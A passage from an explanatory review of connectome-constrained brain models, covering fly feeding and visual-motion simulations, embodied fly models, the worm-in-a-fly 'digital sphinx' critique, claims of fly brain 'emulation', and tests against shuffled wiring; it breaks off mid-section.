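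Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis when activated. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that activating eight of them would be enough to fire MN9. It was less accurate at predicting which types are required. Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing by at least 20% at one or more of eight levels of sugar input. The model identified three of the five types known to be required in flies. Silencing a fourth reduced MN9's firing by less than 20%.

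The model's predictions about things nobody had measured are better evidence. One concerned taste neurons with a receptor called Ir94e, which earlier research had linked to attraction to low salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9 but, unlike bitter neurons, could not fully silence it when the sugar was strong. The team then used light to activate each kind of neuron in real flies while offering them sugar water. Both kinds suppressed feeding on a weak solution, but only the bitter neurons stopped it on a strong one, as the model had predicted.

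The team also tested the model on a circuit they hadn't used to set its free parameter. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch-sensitive neurons trigger grooming through a cell called aBN1. Two groups of these neurons contact aBN1 directly, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings in flies matched this prediction, although the synapse counts alone would suggest that both groups activate it.

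The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1, an arrangement called feed-forward inhibition. Silencing those three in the simulation let the group's signal through. The recordings confirm the outcome, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested the three neurons' role in flies. Here, the synapse count between two cells was misleading on its own, and running the simulation corrected for this by including the surrounding paths.

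### Scoring the screen of 106 cell types

The largest test used a collection of fly strains in which researchers can activate one type of neuron at a time with light. The collection covers 138 cell types in the brain's main feeding region, and the team found 106 of them in FlyWire. For each of the 106, they predicted whether activation at 50 Hz would make MN9 fire. They then tested ten flies and, without knowing the strain, checked whether the rostrum extended.

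| | Rostrum extended | No extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model was right in 101 of 106 cases, an accuracy of 95%. But most cell types don't affect MN9, so always answering "no" would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%, and accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is. The model identified 10 of the 14 real positives, a recall of 71%.

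Its positive predictions are more impressive. Ten of the 11 types the model picked from the 106 extend the rostrum, whereas 11 picked at random would include between one and two, on average. The score depends somewhat on the firing rate the experimenter sets for the simulated neurons, and a rate of 200 Hz added five false positives. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding the screen.

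### Why some predictions failed

A cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another cell type, Scapula, which inhibits a third, Roundup, which excites MN9. In a linear network, the two inhibitory steps would multiply to a positive influence. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in the living fly Scapula fires all the time, and that Phantom works by stopping it from inhibiting Roundup. If so, the map contains all the connections needed to explain Phantom's effect, but the model lacks Scapula's constant firing.

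The model's prediction for Usnea, another cell type, was wrong for a different reason. Real flies need Usnea to start feeding on sugar, but silencing it in the model made little difference. The team guessed that Usnea signals with peptides, so in Usnea alone they reduced an enzyme that cells use to make peptides. The flies then behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. As with the neuron RID in the worm, the signal travels by a route that the synapses do not show.

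A feeding reflex is a favourable case for a model like this. The whole path from taste neuron to motor neuron lies inside the FlyWire volume. It is short and strongly excitatory, and it starts from rest, because a fly normally keeps its proboscis folded until it tastes something. Shiu and colleagues also used this path to set the strength of every synapse in the model.

Later work shows how much these conditions matter. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same neuron model and parameters to BANC, a connectome of another female fly's brain and nerve cord. The team tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour. Seven worked as they do in the animal and stopped working when the team rewired the network.

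In the simulation, a pathway generally affected its target if it supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses. The sugar neurons on the mouthparts supply 7.6% of the input to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, through 38 intermediate cells, and they activated it. The sugar neurons on the legs supply only 0.02% and had no effect on MN9, although real flies extend the proboscis when they step in sugar. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports the same negative result for the leg neurons in the BANC connectome and in a male connectome, MaleCNS.

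Other failures came from specific things the model left out. The fly's escape neuron, the giant fibre, did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because that connection is largely electrical in the animal and the model had no electrical connections. When Minnick and colleagues added an artificial link, the giant fibre activated the motor neuron. A neuron that steers walking, DNa02, turns a real fly towards its own side partly by shortening the strides of the legs there. The simulated network was silent, so DNa02 had no leg activity to reduce. It excited those legs instead and turned the simulated fly the wrong way. The effect reversed once the team gave every neuron some background input, though it fell just short of the threshold they had set in advance.

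Simulation errors can be larger in circuits with strong feedback. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons used to recognise smells. In the BANC simulation, any odour activated 68% of them, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. This happened because the model treated the output of one class of neuron as strong chemical excitation, when in the animal that excitation passes largely through electrical synapses. Minnick and colleagues had to scale the modelled synapses from these neurons to 15% of their nominal strength to get a realistic response.

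Firing rates do not carry over well between connectomes either. In a FlyWire simulation with 200 Hz of sugar input, Muñoz Arias found that MN9 fired about 91 spikes per second, close to the published 93. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation of BANC, the same input rate produced 1.9 spikes per second. Shiu and colleagues had warned that absolute rates were unlikely to be accurate and recommended comparing conditions instead.

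### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A simulated brain without a body can only be compared with the animal neuron by neuron, or through a motor neuron such as MN9. To get behaviour, modellers connect the brain to a physics simulation of the body. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such models, describes how this restores two feedback loops, one through the body's own movements and one through its surroundings. Modellers must also decide how spikes become muscle forces, which nobody has fully measured. Many train an artificial neural network for this step.

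*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of this with a deliberately absurd model that puts the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* into the body of a fly. The paper's diagram shows 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons. As in Shiu's model, synapse counts set the strengths of the connections and transmitters set their signs. But the model's neurons, like most worm neurons, vary smoothly in activity instead of firing spikes.

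The fly's body has 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its joints. The team fed these signals into the worm's sensory neurons in random combinations, regardless of whether a neuron detects touch or chemicals in a real worm. An artificial network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, which rewards good performance, to copy the leg movements of real flies. They kept the worm's connections and the sensory inputs fixed.

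The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

The knowledge of how to walk must be in the decoder, because training changed nothing else. A simplified version shows how this works. Let s be the readings from the leg sensors, and suppose that some controller C produces good walking by applying the forces C(s). The worm network turns s into motor-neuron activity F(s). As long as F gives a different pattern of activity for each leg position that comes up during walking, a decoder can undo F and then apply C:

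D(F(s)) = C(F⁻¹(F(s))) = C(s).

If we replace the worm's wiring with another network that also keeps the positions distinct, F changes, training produces a different D, and the legs move as before. We can therefore learn almost nothing about F from the walking. A real recurrent network also retains traces of earlier inputs, so the decoder has more information to use.

Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Engineers already do this in reservoir computing, where they train only the readout of a fixed random network. But the team had not run the comparison when eLife published the paper in August 2026, and a reviewer asked them to add it. Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might be using a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. If so, the sphinx would be somewhat more meaningful than its builders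 say, but still a poor model of a fly.

A third reviewer asked how anyone could have detected the problem if the brain had come from a fly and the model had looked plausible. Researchers would have to check claims about the parts, for example by silencing an identified neuron in both the model and the animal and comparing the results. Better walking would not have revealed the problem. Shiu and colleagues' prediction about the Ir94e neurons passed such a test. The sphinx cannot be tested this way because its "touch neurons" do not correspond to anything in a fly.

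### The claims of "emulation" and "upload"

Brunton and colleagues were responding to a video that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released in March 2026. It shows a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. According to Futurism, co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described emulation as copying a brain synapse by synapse and running it. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) discusses future human uploads that would keep a person's memories and values.

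The brain in the demonstration is essentially the model of Shiu, who now works at Eon. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes a claim that this model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure comes from the screen of 106 cell types, which concerned one motor neuron. Always answering "no" in that screen would be 87% accurate.

Eon Systems' own technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It explains that the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The simulated brain influences these controllers through a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. One type sets the forward speed, two set the turning and others start grooming. The team chose by hand how strongly each should act. They also connected a trained model of the fly's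 visual system, but they call its activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. They compare their approach to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. They say the results do not prove that structure alone can produce a fly's behaviour.

These concessions came five months before the eLife paper and address part of its criticism. Eon's fly also has an advantage over the sphinx, because sugar in the virtual world activates the fly's actual sugar neurons, and the outputs come from neurons with known roles in turning, grooming and feeding. The realistic gait is still not evidence for the brain model, since a trained controller produces it. The brain model might determine when the fly turns, stops or eats, but Eon describes no run with a shuffled brain, so we can't tell how much of that depends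 on the wiring.

Other modellers train the connectome itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's wiring as the architecture of a controller for its body. Brunton and colleagues did not train the synapses in their worm model, and they warn that doing so would make a model even harder to interpret.

### Fly bodies without a trained decoder

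If a trained decoder can hide the fact that a simulated brain is useless, the obvious remedy is to leave out the decoder. Minnick and colleagues used fixed rules to connect their BANC simulation, which has 172,433 neurons, to a simulated body. In direct response to the sphinx, they write, "Our interface has no trained part."

The fly had to find 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas. It reached 95% of them on average. With a rewired brain that kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, it reached 18%. Without its mushroom body, the region that contains the Kenyon cells, it reached 11%. The team also disconnected the fly's senses, started it at a different angle and replayed the leg commands from successful runs. It then reached only 2%, so in the successful runs it was using feedback from its surroundings.

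These results look like strong evidence that the wiring contains a circuit for navigation. But the interface includes two rules that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand, and one of them does the steering. It compares the odour on the left and right and slows the legs on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the source. As Muñoz Arias describes the rule, it multiplies those legs' drive by

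1 − 0.8 × |e| × v,

where e is the difference in odour between the two sides and v, the "valence", is a single number calculated from the output neurons of the mushroom body. With e at 0.5 and the intact brain's valence of 1.41, the legs on that side drop to 44% of their normal drive, a sharp turn. The rewired brain's valence was 0.11, which leaves them at 96%, so the fly hardly turns at all.

Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that the brain supplies only v and that their experiments do not show that the brain computes the turn. In one arena, they fixed v near its normal value in flies without a mushroom body, and every fly found all the food again.

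Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and took this further. The rebuilt fly reached 71% of the sources instead of 95%, which missed the standard of fidelity that Muñoz Arias had set in advance, but the pattern across brains was similar. These are the average numbers of sources reached, out of 32:

| Brain | Valence from the network | Valence fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
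| Mushroom-body cells removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

Once v was fixed, a scrambled or damaged brain navigated as well as the real one. Without the steering rule, even the intact brain found only 1.9 sources on average, no better than wandering at random. In the male connectome, where Muñoz Arias rescaled the valence separately for each network, the shuffled brain found 23.6 sources and the intact one found 19.7.

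The brain's contribution to v is nontrivial, because the odour signal has to cross several layers of real connections to produce it. When Minnick and colleagues weakened the synapses that a real fly weakens as it learns to avoid a smell, v fell to −0.33 and the same rule turned the simulated fly away. But the comparison with rewired brains tested only whether the network could produce a large positive number. Removing the trained decoder prevented a hidden network from learning the task, but a few lines of code could still do the navigating.

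Muñoz Arias also looked for behaviour that needs no trained decoder or steering rule, by sending motor neuron spikes directly to simulated muscles or joint motors. Simulations of both connectomes extended the proboscis when the mouthparts touched sugar. When something pushed a leg joint, the motor neurons opposed the push, and this reflex appeared in 39 of 40 versions of the body with different kinds of muscle and motor. In most versions of the test, the reflex was also stronger with the real wiring than with any shuffled version, even when the shuffling only exchanged partners within each cell type.

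The wiring did not hold the body up or coordinate the six legs. The fly tipped over when placed on the ground without a walking controller.

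## The fly visual system: what wiring and task together determine

Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain using one strength for all synapses and the same time constants for all neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead found such values by training. Their model, flyvis, covers the fly's circuits for detecting visual motion. They took the connections from a connectome and trained the rest of the model to estimate movement in film clips, without using neural recordings. They could then compare the model's neurons with decades of published recordings.

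### A large network with few unknowns

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets. The optic lobe behind them repeats much the same circuit in columns, one per facet. Lappalainen and colleagues used this regularity to build a large network from partial data. Their two electron-microscope datasets contained 1,801 neurons. Annotators had assigned only about 830 of these to a column, and an algorithm placed the rest according to their synapses. The team combined the results into one standard circuit and copied it across 721 columns, which gave a model with 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

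Many neurons in this part of the brain do not fire spikes, so the model tracks each neuron's voltage directly:

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest + e_i + Σ_j α σ N f(V_j)

The sum runs over every neuron j that connects to neuron i. e_i is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive. f passes on positive voltages and replaces negative ones with zero. The weight of a connection is the product of its synapse count N, its sign σ (+1 or −1) and the strength of a single synapse, α. N comes from the connectome and most of the signs come from gene expression, although the team had to guess the transmitter for a minority of cell types.

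That leaves α, the time constant τ and the resting voltage V_rest for training to find. All neurons of one type share τ and V_rest, and all connections between the same two types share α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 neuron may be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1. (Like worm neurons, these cell types have code names.)

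Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how far each assumption reduces the number of unknown parameters:

| Assumption added | Parameters left to find |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | about 2.2 billion |
| Every column contains the same circuit | 3,046,355 |
| Connections span at most five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 observed pairs of cell types connect | about 55,000 |
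| Strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The 734 parameters consist of 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. There are 65 of each rather than 64 because the model splits one very large neuron, CT1, into two parts. The repeating columns reduce the number of parameters the most, and anatomists could describe these columns long before they had a connectome. The synapse-level data then reduce the number about 500-fold.

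A referee asked whether the method would work in other brain regions, which do not repeat so neatly. The team replied in the paper's *Peer Review File* that sharing parameters within cell types is enough. They estimated that a model of the whole fly brain would have about 39,000 free parameters, compared with about 17 billion if the wiring were unknown.

### Training on film clips

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on 23 sequences from *Sintel*, an animated film for which the true movement at every pixel is available. The model's photoreceptors received the film, and a second network, the decoder, estimated the direction and speed of movement at each point from the activity of 34 cell types. They adjusted the parameters of both networks by gradient descent to reduce the error. According to Dhawan's *FlyHack* (2026), the decoder has 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as the brain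 model.

A trained decoder also made the worm's brain appear to walk like a fly. The flyvis decoder is more limited because it receives the activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with an earlier one, so the brain model has to make that comparison. Lappalainen and colleagues also checked the model's individual neurons, rather than relying on good motion estimates as evidence that it resembled a fly.

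The motion estimates were mediocre. One referee pointed out that ordinary convolutional networks, whose connections were learned, did much better. Another noted that, relative to those networks' performance, training had improved the brain model only slightly over one with random parameters.

The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. The models ended up with different parameters and similar but not identical errors. Most of the published comparisons use the ten models with the lowest error.

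### Predictions for individual neurons

Some visual neurons respond to brightening and others to darkening. Earlier experiments had established the preference of 32 of the cell types in the model. For each type, Lappalainen and colleagues showed the models bright and dark flashes and computed

(r_bright − r_dark) / (r_bright + r_dark),

where r is the peak response. The median across the models had the correct sign for all 32 types. The best single model was right for 30, whereas coin flips would be right for about 16.

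T4 and T5 neurons are the fly's best-known motion detectors. T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes, a to d, that prefer different directions. The models correctly predicted that both types are selective for direction and that their nine main input types are not.

The best group of models also detects motion in a way that matches experiments on real T4 cells. For example, T4c, which prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 neurons at the centre of its visual field and delayed inhibition from Mi4 and CT1, which respond to a point slightly higher up. An edge moving upwards reaches the centre first, so T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. When an edge moves downwards, it reaches the higher point first, so the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and suppresses the response.

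Lappalainen and colleagues report that the ten best models agree with recordings from 26 studies. But Tm4 neurons in the models responded to brightening, when they actually respond to darkening. A referee of the first draft also asked why T5 neurons responded to bright edges in many of the models, since they don't in flies.

The models also made predictions that no one could have made from a single neuron's connections alone. To detect direction, a neuron needs input arranged unevenly across several columns. Nineteen types have such input, but the models predicted that only 12 would be selective for direction. One of the 12, TmY3, receives no input from the known motion detectors, so it could belong to a separate motion pathway. Nobody had recorded from TmY3 when the paper appeared.

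### Which information the predictions need

To find out which constraints mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues trained further sets of 50 models with less information from the connectome. They also built 50 models with the full wiring but random parameters, and trained only the decoder.

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Direction selectivity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
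| Full wiring, trained parameters | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | accurate | poor | poor |
| Signs and connections between neurons, but no synapse counts; trained | accurate | accurate | poor |
| Only which cell types connect; trained | poor | poor | poor |

The random models predicted light and dark preferences well because most of that information is in the signs and connections. For example, photoreceptors inhibit the next cell, L1, and L1 inhibits Mi1, so light excites Mi1 whatever the exact strengths are. Predictions of light and dark preference stayed accurate in every version that included the measured signs. The 32 correct preferences are therefore weaker evidence for the training.

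Direction selectivity also depends on timing, because one input has to arrive later than another. Random time constants and connection strengths rarely produce the right delays, but training on the task did. These delays are the task's largest contribution beyond the wiring.

The team also tested how finely they had to divide the neurons into types. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type and the four T5 subtypes into another did not make the predictions worse. But when they merged all neurons into just three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions were about as poor as with random parameters. Shiu and colleagues distinguished even less between neurons and still predicted feeding behaviour well, but feeding is a reflex that only needs enough excitation to reach a motor neuron, so it is less sensitive to timing.

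These tests mostly withhold information about the wiring. They do not show how well a different wiring would perform. A referee asked about this, and Liu later tested it with mirrored and shuffled versions of flyvis.

### Why sparse wiring might help

Lappalainen and colleagues attribute part of their success to each neuron connecting to few others. If the wiring diagram rules out most connections, fewer connection strengths need to be set in training and, they argue, there are fewer ways to solve the task.

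They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with six hidden layers of 128 neurons. They pruned each network to a chosen density of connections and let it stand in for a brain with a measured connectome. They then built a second network with the same connections and signs, but unknown strengths and resting voltages, and trained it on the same digits. The median correlation between the responses of corresponding neurons in the two networks was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did.

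Also giving the second network each connection's strength, with a random error of up to 50%, removed most of the difference and raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density. The team places flyvis between these two conditions, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types but not their absolute strengths.

A referee objected that the low correlation in dense networks might not mean that the networks work differently. Suppose neuron 1 detects loops and neuron 2 detects vertical strokes. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the neighbouring layers, a second network can have these roles reversed and the weights swapped to match. It then recognises digits in the same way, but neuron 1's responses in the two networks may be uncorrelated. In a sparse network, the two neurons connect to different neurons, so their roles usually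 can't be swapped.

The objection weakens the claim that sparse networks have fewer possible mechanisms. It weakens the practical point less, because someone who wants to know what neuron 1 does still needs to know which job it has. The same referee was unimpressed by the second test, in which training explicitly rewards the network for staying close to the measured strengths.

### Opposite answers at nearly the same error

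Even with sparse wiring, synapse counts and a task, the 50 flyvis models do not all work in the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped them by how T4c responded to film clips and found three groups:

| T4c's preferred direction | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up (correct) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The errors of the first two groups differ by less than 0.4%. In the models with downward-preferring T4c cells, two inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, have swapped roles. They cover opposite sides of T4c's visual field. In a real fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to darkness. If these preferences are reversed, a bright edge triggers inhibition from the lower side instead of the upper one, and T4c responds to downward motion.

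Training on the task probably favors neither arrangement strongly, because the decoder learns what each cell type's activity means. It can interpret a T4c that signals "down" as easily as one that signals "up".

The correct group had the lowest error, and across all 50 models, lower error went with more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (r = 0.60). Lappalainen and colleagues therefore suggested that task error could help rank models by how likely they are to be right. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested this by retraining such models under nominally identical conditions. The group with the lowest error did not reliably match real neurons, and small differences in performance were enough to change the ranking, which is unsurprising given a margin as narrow as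 5.297 against 5.316.

A recording works better, because measuring one cell type can determine the preferences of others. If researchers keep only the models in which T4c prefers upward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 also have the correct preferences in those models.

Choosing between the models is harder for neurons that nobody has recorded. The supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* groups the models by their predictions for TmY3. In two of the four groups TmY3 is not selective for direction, and in each of the other two it prefers a different direction. The team favours the group in which TmY3's inputs all have the correct light or dark preferences, so the team's most novel prediction also relies on recordings of other neurons.

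One referee concluded that wiring and task alone cannot identify the mechanism, even in this well-studied system, and objected to the abstract's emphasis on connectivity as the only measurement. The team agreed that the two constraints are unlikely to single out one model in general, but pointed out that the models predicted most of the light and dark preferences correctly without having to be selected by their neural activity.

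The choice of task adds another uncertainty. Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found that the predicted responses of individual neurons depend on the task the network is trained on (*Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*).

### Mechanistic claims across the 50 models

Because the 50 models are public, Dhawan could check whether conclusions about one of them hold for the others. The first result is that only 190 of the 400 preferred directions for T4 and T5 cells (eight subtypes in each of 50 models) were within 45° of those in real flies. Random directions would give about 100. The ten best models did better, with 51 out of 80. The published agreement with experiments therefore describes medians and the best models, and a model picked at random from the 50 would be a poor guide to a given cell's preferred direction.

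The ranking is slightly doubtful. It is based on an error value stored with the models, and the release does not document exactly how that value was calculated or whether the test clips were separate from the training clips.

Dhawan then silenced all T4 and T5 neurons and compared each model's motion estimates with its normal ones on eight clips. In 40 models the estimates matched on at most two clips, as expected if these cells detect the motion. They matched on three or four clips in eight other models, and on six clips in two. But silencing T4 and T5 also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs, so even in the 40 models, the estimates might fail because the decoder has lost inputs it was trained on, rather than because no other neuron detects motion.

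Dhawan also searched, without using the decoder, for a small set of cell types that keeps T4 and T5 tuned to their usual directions. The search started with the photoreceptors, the first relay layer and T4 and T5 themselves, then added whichever type helped most, one at a time. In 25 of the 50 models, adding 15 or fewer types restored the tuning of at least six of the eight subtypes. Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, TmY15 in 23 and Mi4 in 17, but the other added types varied.

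The motion pathways that anatomists describe were sufficient in only four models. They still did much better than random sets of the same size, nearly all of which scored zero. The criterion was lenient because it ignored how strongly the cells responded. When Dhawan required responses between half and twice their normal size, only two of the six successful sets in the ten best models still passed.

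The answers also depended on how Dhawan removed a connection. Its signal can be replaced with zero or with an average, taken from the same film clip or from others. With averages from the same clip, a search found sets of about four or five connections that seemed to reproduce the motion estimates in 16 of 20 cases. But 13 of these "circuits" contained no path from the photoreceptors to the decoder. The averages differed from clip to clip, so they supplied information about the movement even though the photoreceptors' signals could not reach the decoder.

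Averages from other clips avoid most of this leak. Dhawan used them to measure the effect of removing each of the 604 connections and compared the results with estimates from edge attribution patching, a method from transformer research that estimates such effects from gradients. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured effects when designed for replacement with averages, but only 0.13 when designed for replacement with zero. The zero-based estimates still identified most of the same important connections.

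Dhawan also tried a stimulus outside the training task. Flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeating brightness gradients, as if it were moving. Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would signal motion in the direction flies turn. For each of the pattern's two orientations, only three models did so, and none did so for both. One possible reason is that training rewarded accurate motion estimates, and signaling motion in a still image is an error.

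### Degeneracy in a small circuit

The variation among the flyvis models is another case of degeneracy, which also allowed a worm model to imitate a peptide signal with synapses. The classic demonstration used the pyloric circuit, which produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the neurons' electrical properties and the strengths of the synapses. They found that very different combinations could produce almost identical rhythms.

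Knowing both the layout of such a circuit and its rhythm is therefore not enough to work out its parameters. The result also suggests that two healthy animals may have quite different parameters, in which case no single set is correct.

Some degeneracy does not matter for understanding a circuit. In flyvis, doubling the resting voltage and all the input weights of a neuron that is not a photoreceptor doubles its voltage. Halving all its output weights then leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and the mechanism is the same. Lappalainen and colleagues allow for this by rescaling each neuron's activity before averaging across models. But rescaling cannot turn an upward-preferring T4c into a downward-preferring one, so that difference does matter.

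Different activity can also produce the same output. Suppose two neurons receive the same input, 1, and a third adds their responses. With gains of 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 2. If we swap the gains, the wiring and the total stay the same, but the neuron that was more active is now less active. If we record a response of 1.5 from the first neuron, we know without recording the second that its response is 0.5. Similarly, several different circuits can sometimes explain one behaviour of an artificial network.

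### How many neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of simulated networks. One network, the "teacher", stands for a brain. The other, the "student", receives the teacher's connectome but not the properties of its individual neurons. A network of this kind follows an equation such as

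τ dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij r_j, with r_j = φ(g_j x_j + b_j).

Here x_i is the voltage of neuron i, r_j is the firing rate of neuron j and φ is a fixed non-linear function. The teacher and student have the same weights W, but the student is not given the teacher's gains g and biases b, which determine how readily each neuron responds. A network of N neurons has up to N² weights but only 2N gains and biases, so the connectome supplies most of the parameters.

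The remaining unknowns are often enough to change the activity. In a talk on the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that a connectome often does not determine the dynamics of a network that performs a particular task. The same is true of the flyvis models, which have 734 unknowns.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar then trained students to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons. Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity (how many independent patterns combine to produce it), not on the size of the network. Students without the connectome could match the recorded neurons but failed to predict the rest.

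A simplified network shows why size need not matter. Suppose the weights have the form

W_ij = a_i p_j + c_i q_j.

The total input to neuron i is then a_i K + c_i L, where K = Σ_j p_j r_j and L = Σ_j q_j r_j. Only these two signals drive the neurons, however many neurons there are. We can find K and L without knowing the gains and biases they depend on.

We can calculate a neuron's total input from a recording of its voltage over time, because the equation above rearranges to input = x + τ dx/dt. Suppose neuron A has a = 1 and c = 1, neuron B has a = 1 and c = −1, and at some moment their inputs are 2 and 4. Then K + L = 2 and K − L = 4, so K = 3 and L = −1. An unrecorded neuron with a = 2 and c = 1 must receive 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. By doing this at every moment for every neuron, we can predict all the voltages from two recordings.

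The connectome is essential because it supplies a and c for the neurons we did not record. It also matters which neurons we record, because if B had a = 2 and c = 2, its input would always be twice A's and recording it would add no information. In general, a network driven by D independent signals needs at least D suitable recordings. To convert a neuron's predicted voltage into a firing rate, we would still need its gain and bias.

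Beiran and Litwin-Kumar applied their method to networks based on two real connectomes, the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and the one that tracks heading in adult flies. But the teachers were simulations, and the student always used the same type of equation as the teacher. In a living animal, peptides and electrical synapses could make that equation wrong, and more recordings of the same kind would not necessarily correct the error.

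Their theory can also estimate which neurons would be most useful to record next. In flyvis, recording T4c distinguishes the upward group of models from the downward one, but recording a cell type that responds identically in both would not. Visual scenes drive hundreds of columns independently, so optic lobe activity may have many dimensions. But if neurons of the same type share their properties, as flyvis assumes, recording one also provides information about its copies in the other columns.

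## Does the real wiring matter? Comparisons with shuffled wiring

Researchers who build a model on a connectome often build it again on null wiring, a shuffled or rewired network that keeps some properties of the real one. If the model with the real wiring performs better, they conclude that structure shapes function. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) make this argument about tasks that flies don't perform. They took the 25.6 million connections of a male fly's connectome, ignored the synapse counts and set the strength of each connection by training. The network learned to add whole numbers with totals of up to 100 and answered 92.77% of unseen sums correctly. Networks with null wiring averaged 67.93%.

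To make the shuffled wiring, Cho and colleagues repeatedly picked two connections, a→b and c→d, and exchanged their targets to give a→d and c→b. These "degree-preserving" swaps keep each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same. Both kinds of network also had the same training budget and settings, so the team attributes the difference to the finer organisation of the fly's wiring. How well the comparison supports this conclusion depends on what else the swaps changed and whether the same settings suit both networks.

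### What the shuffle changes

Swaps that preserve degree can still greatly change other properties of the wiring. In the fly, about 30% of connections are reciprocal, meaning the target neuron also connects back. Cho and colleagues' swaps reduced this to about 0.5%. In their second task, which pairs signals from the legs with sentences, the shortest route from the sensory neurons to the output neurons averaged 2.55 steps in the real wiring and 1.38 in the rewired networks.

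Shorter routes in the shuffled wiring can reverse the result of a comparison. Park (2026) found this in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, using simulated animals that evolve to find food. Their brains started from either a compressed fly connectome or shuffled versions of it. In the connectome, 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes straight to the neurons that command movement. Two standard shuffles, one of them degree-preserving, raised this to more than 10%. After about 550 generations, the shuffled brains scored 0.20 and 0.22 units of fitness higher than the real wiring, which typically scored between 2 and 3.

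Park then shuffled only the interior of the brain, keeping every connection that leaves a sensory neuron or enters a motor one. The average difference from the real wiring was now within 0.10 units, the margin Park had chosen for treating two results as equal. Adding shortcuts to the real connectome raised its fitness by 0.44, while rewiring the same boundary connections without creating shortcuts made almost no difference. The standard shuffles had therefore tested whether a direct route from smell to movement helps in this simulated world. Brains with the standard shuffles pulled ahead of the real wiring late in evolution. They did not differ detectably from it in fitness averaged over the whole run, which was the main measure Park had registered in advance, although adding shortcuts still raised the real wiring's score on that measure by 0.26.

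### Three ways to set the unknown parameters

Modellers have to supply the numbers that a connectome leaves out, such as the excitability of cells and the speed at which synapses change, and they often adjust these values until the model with the real wiring works. Liu distinguishes three ways of setting them in a comparison with null wiring:

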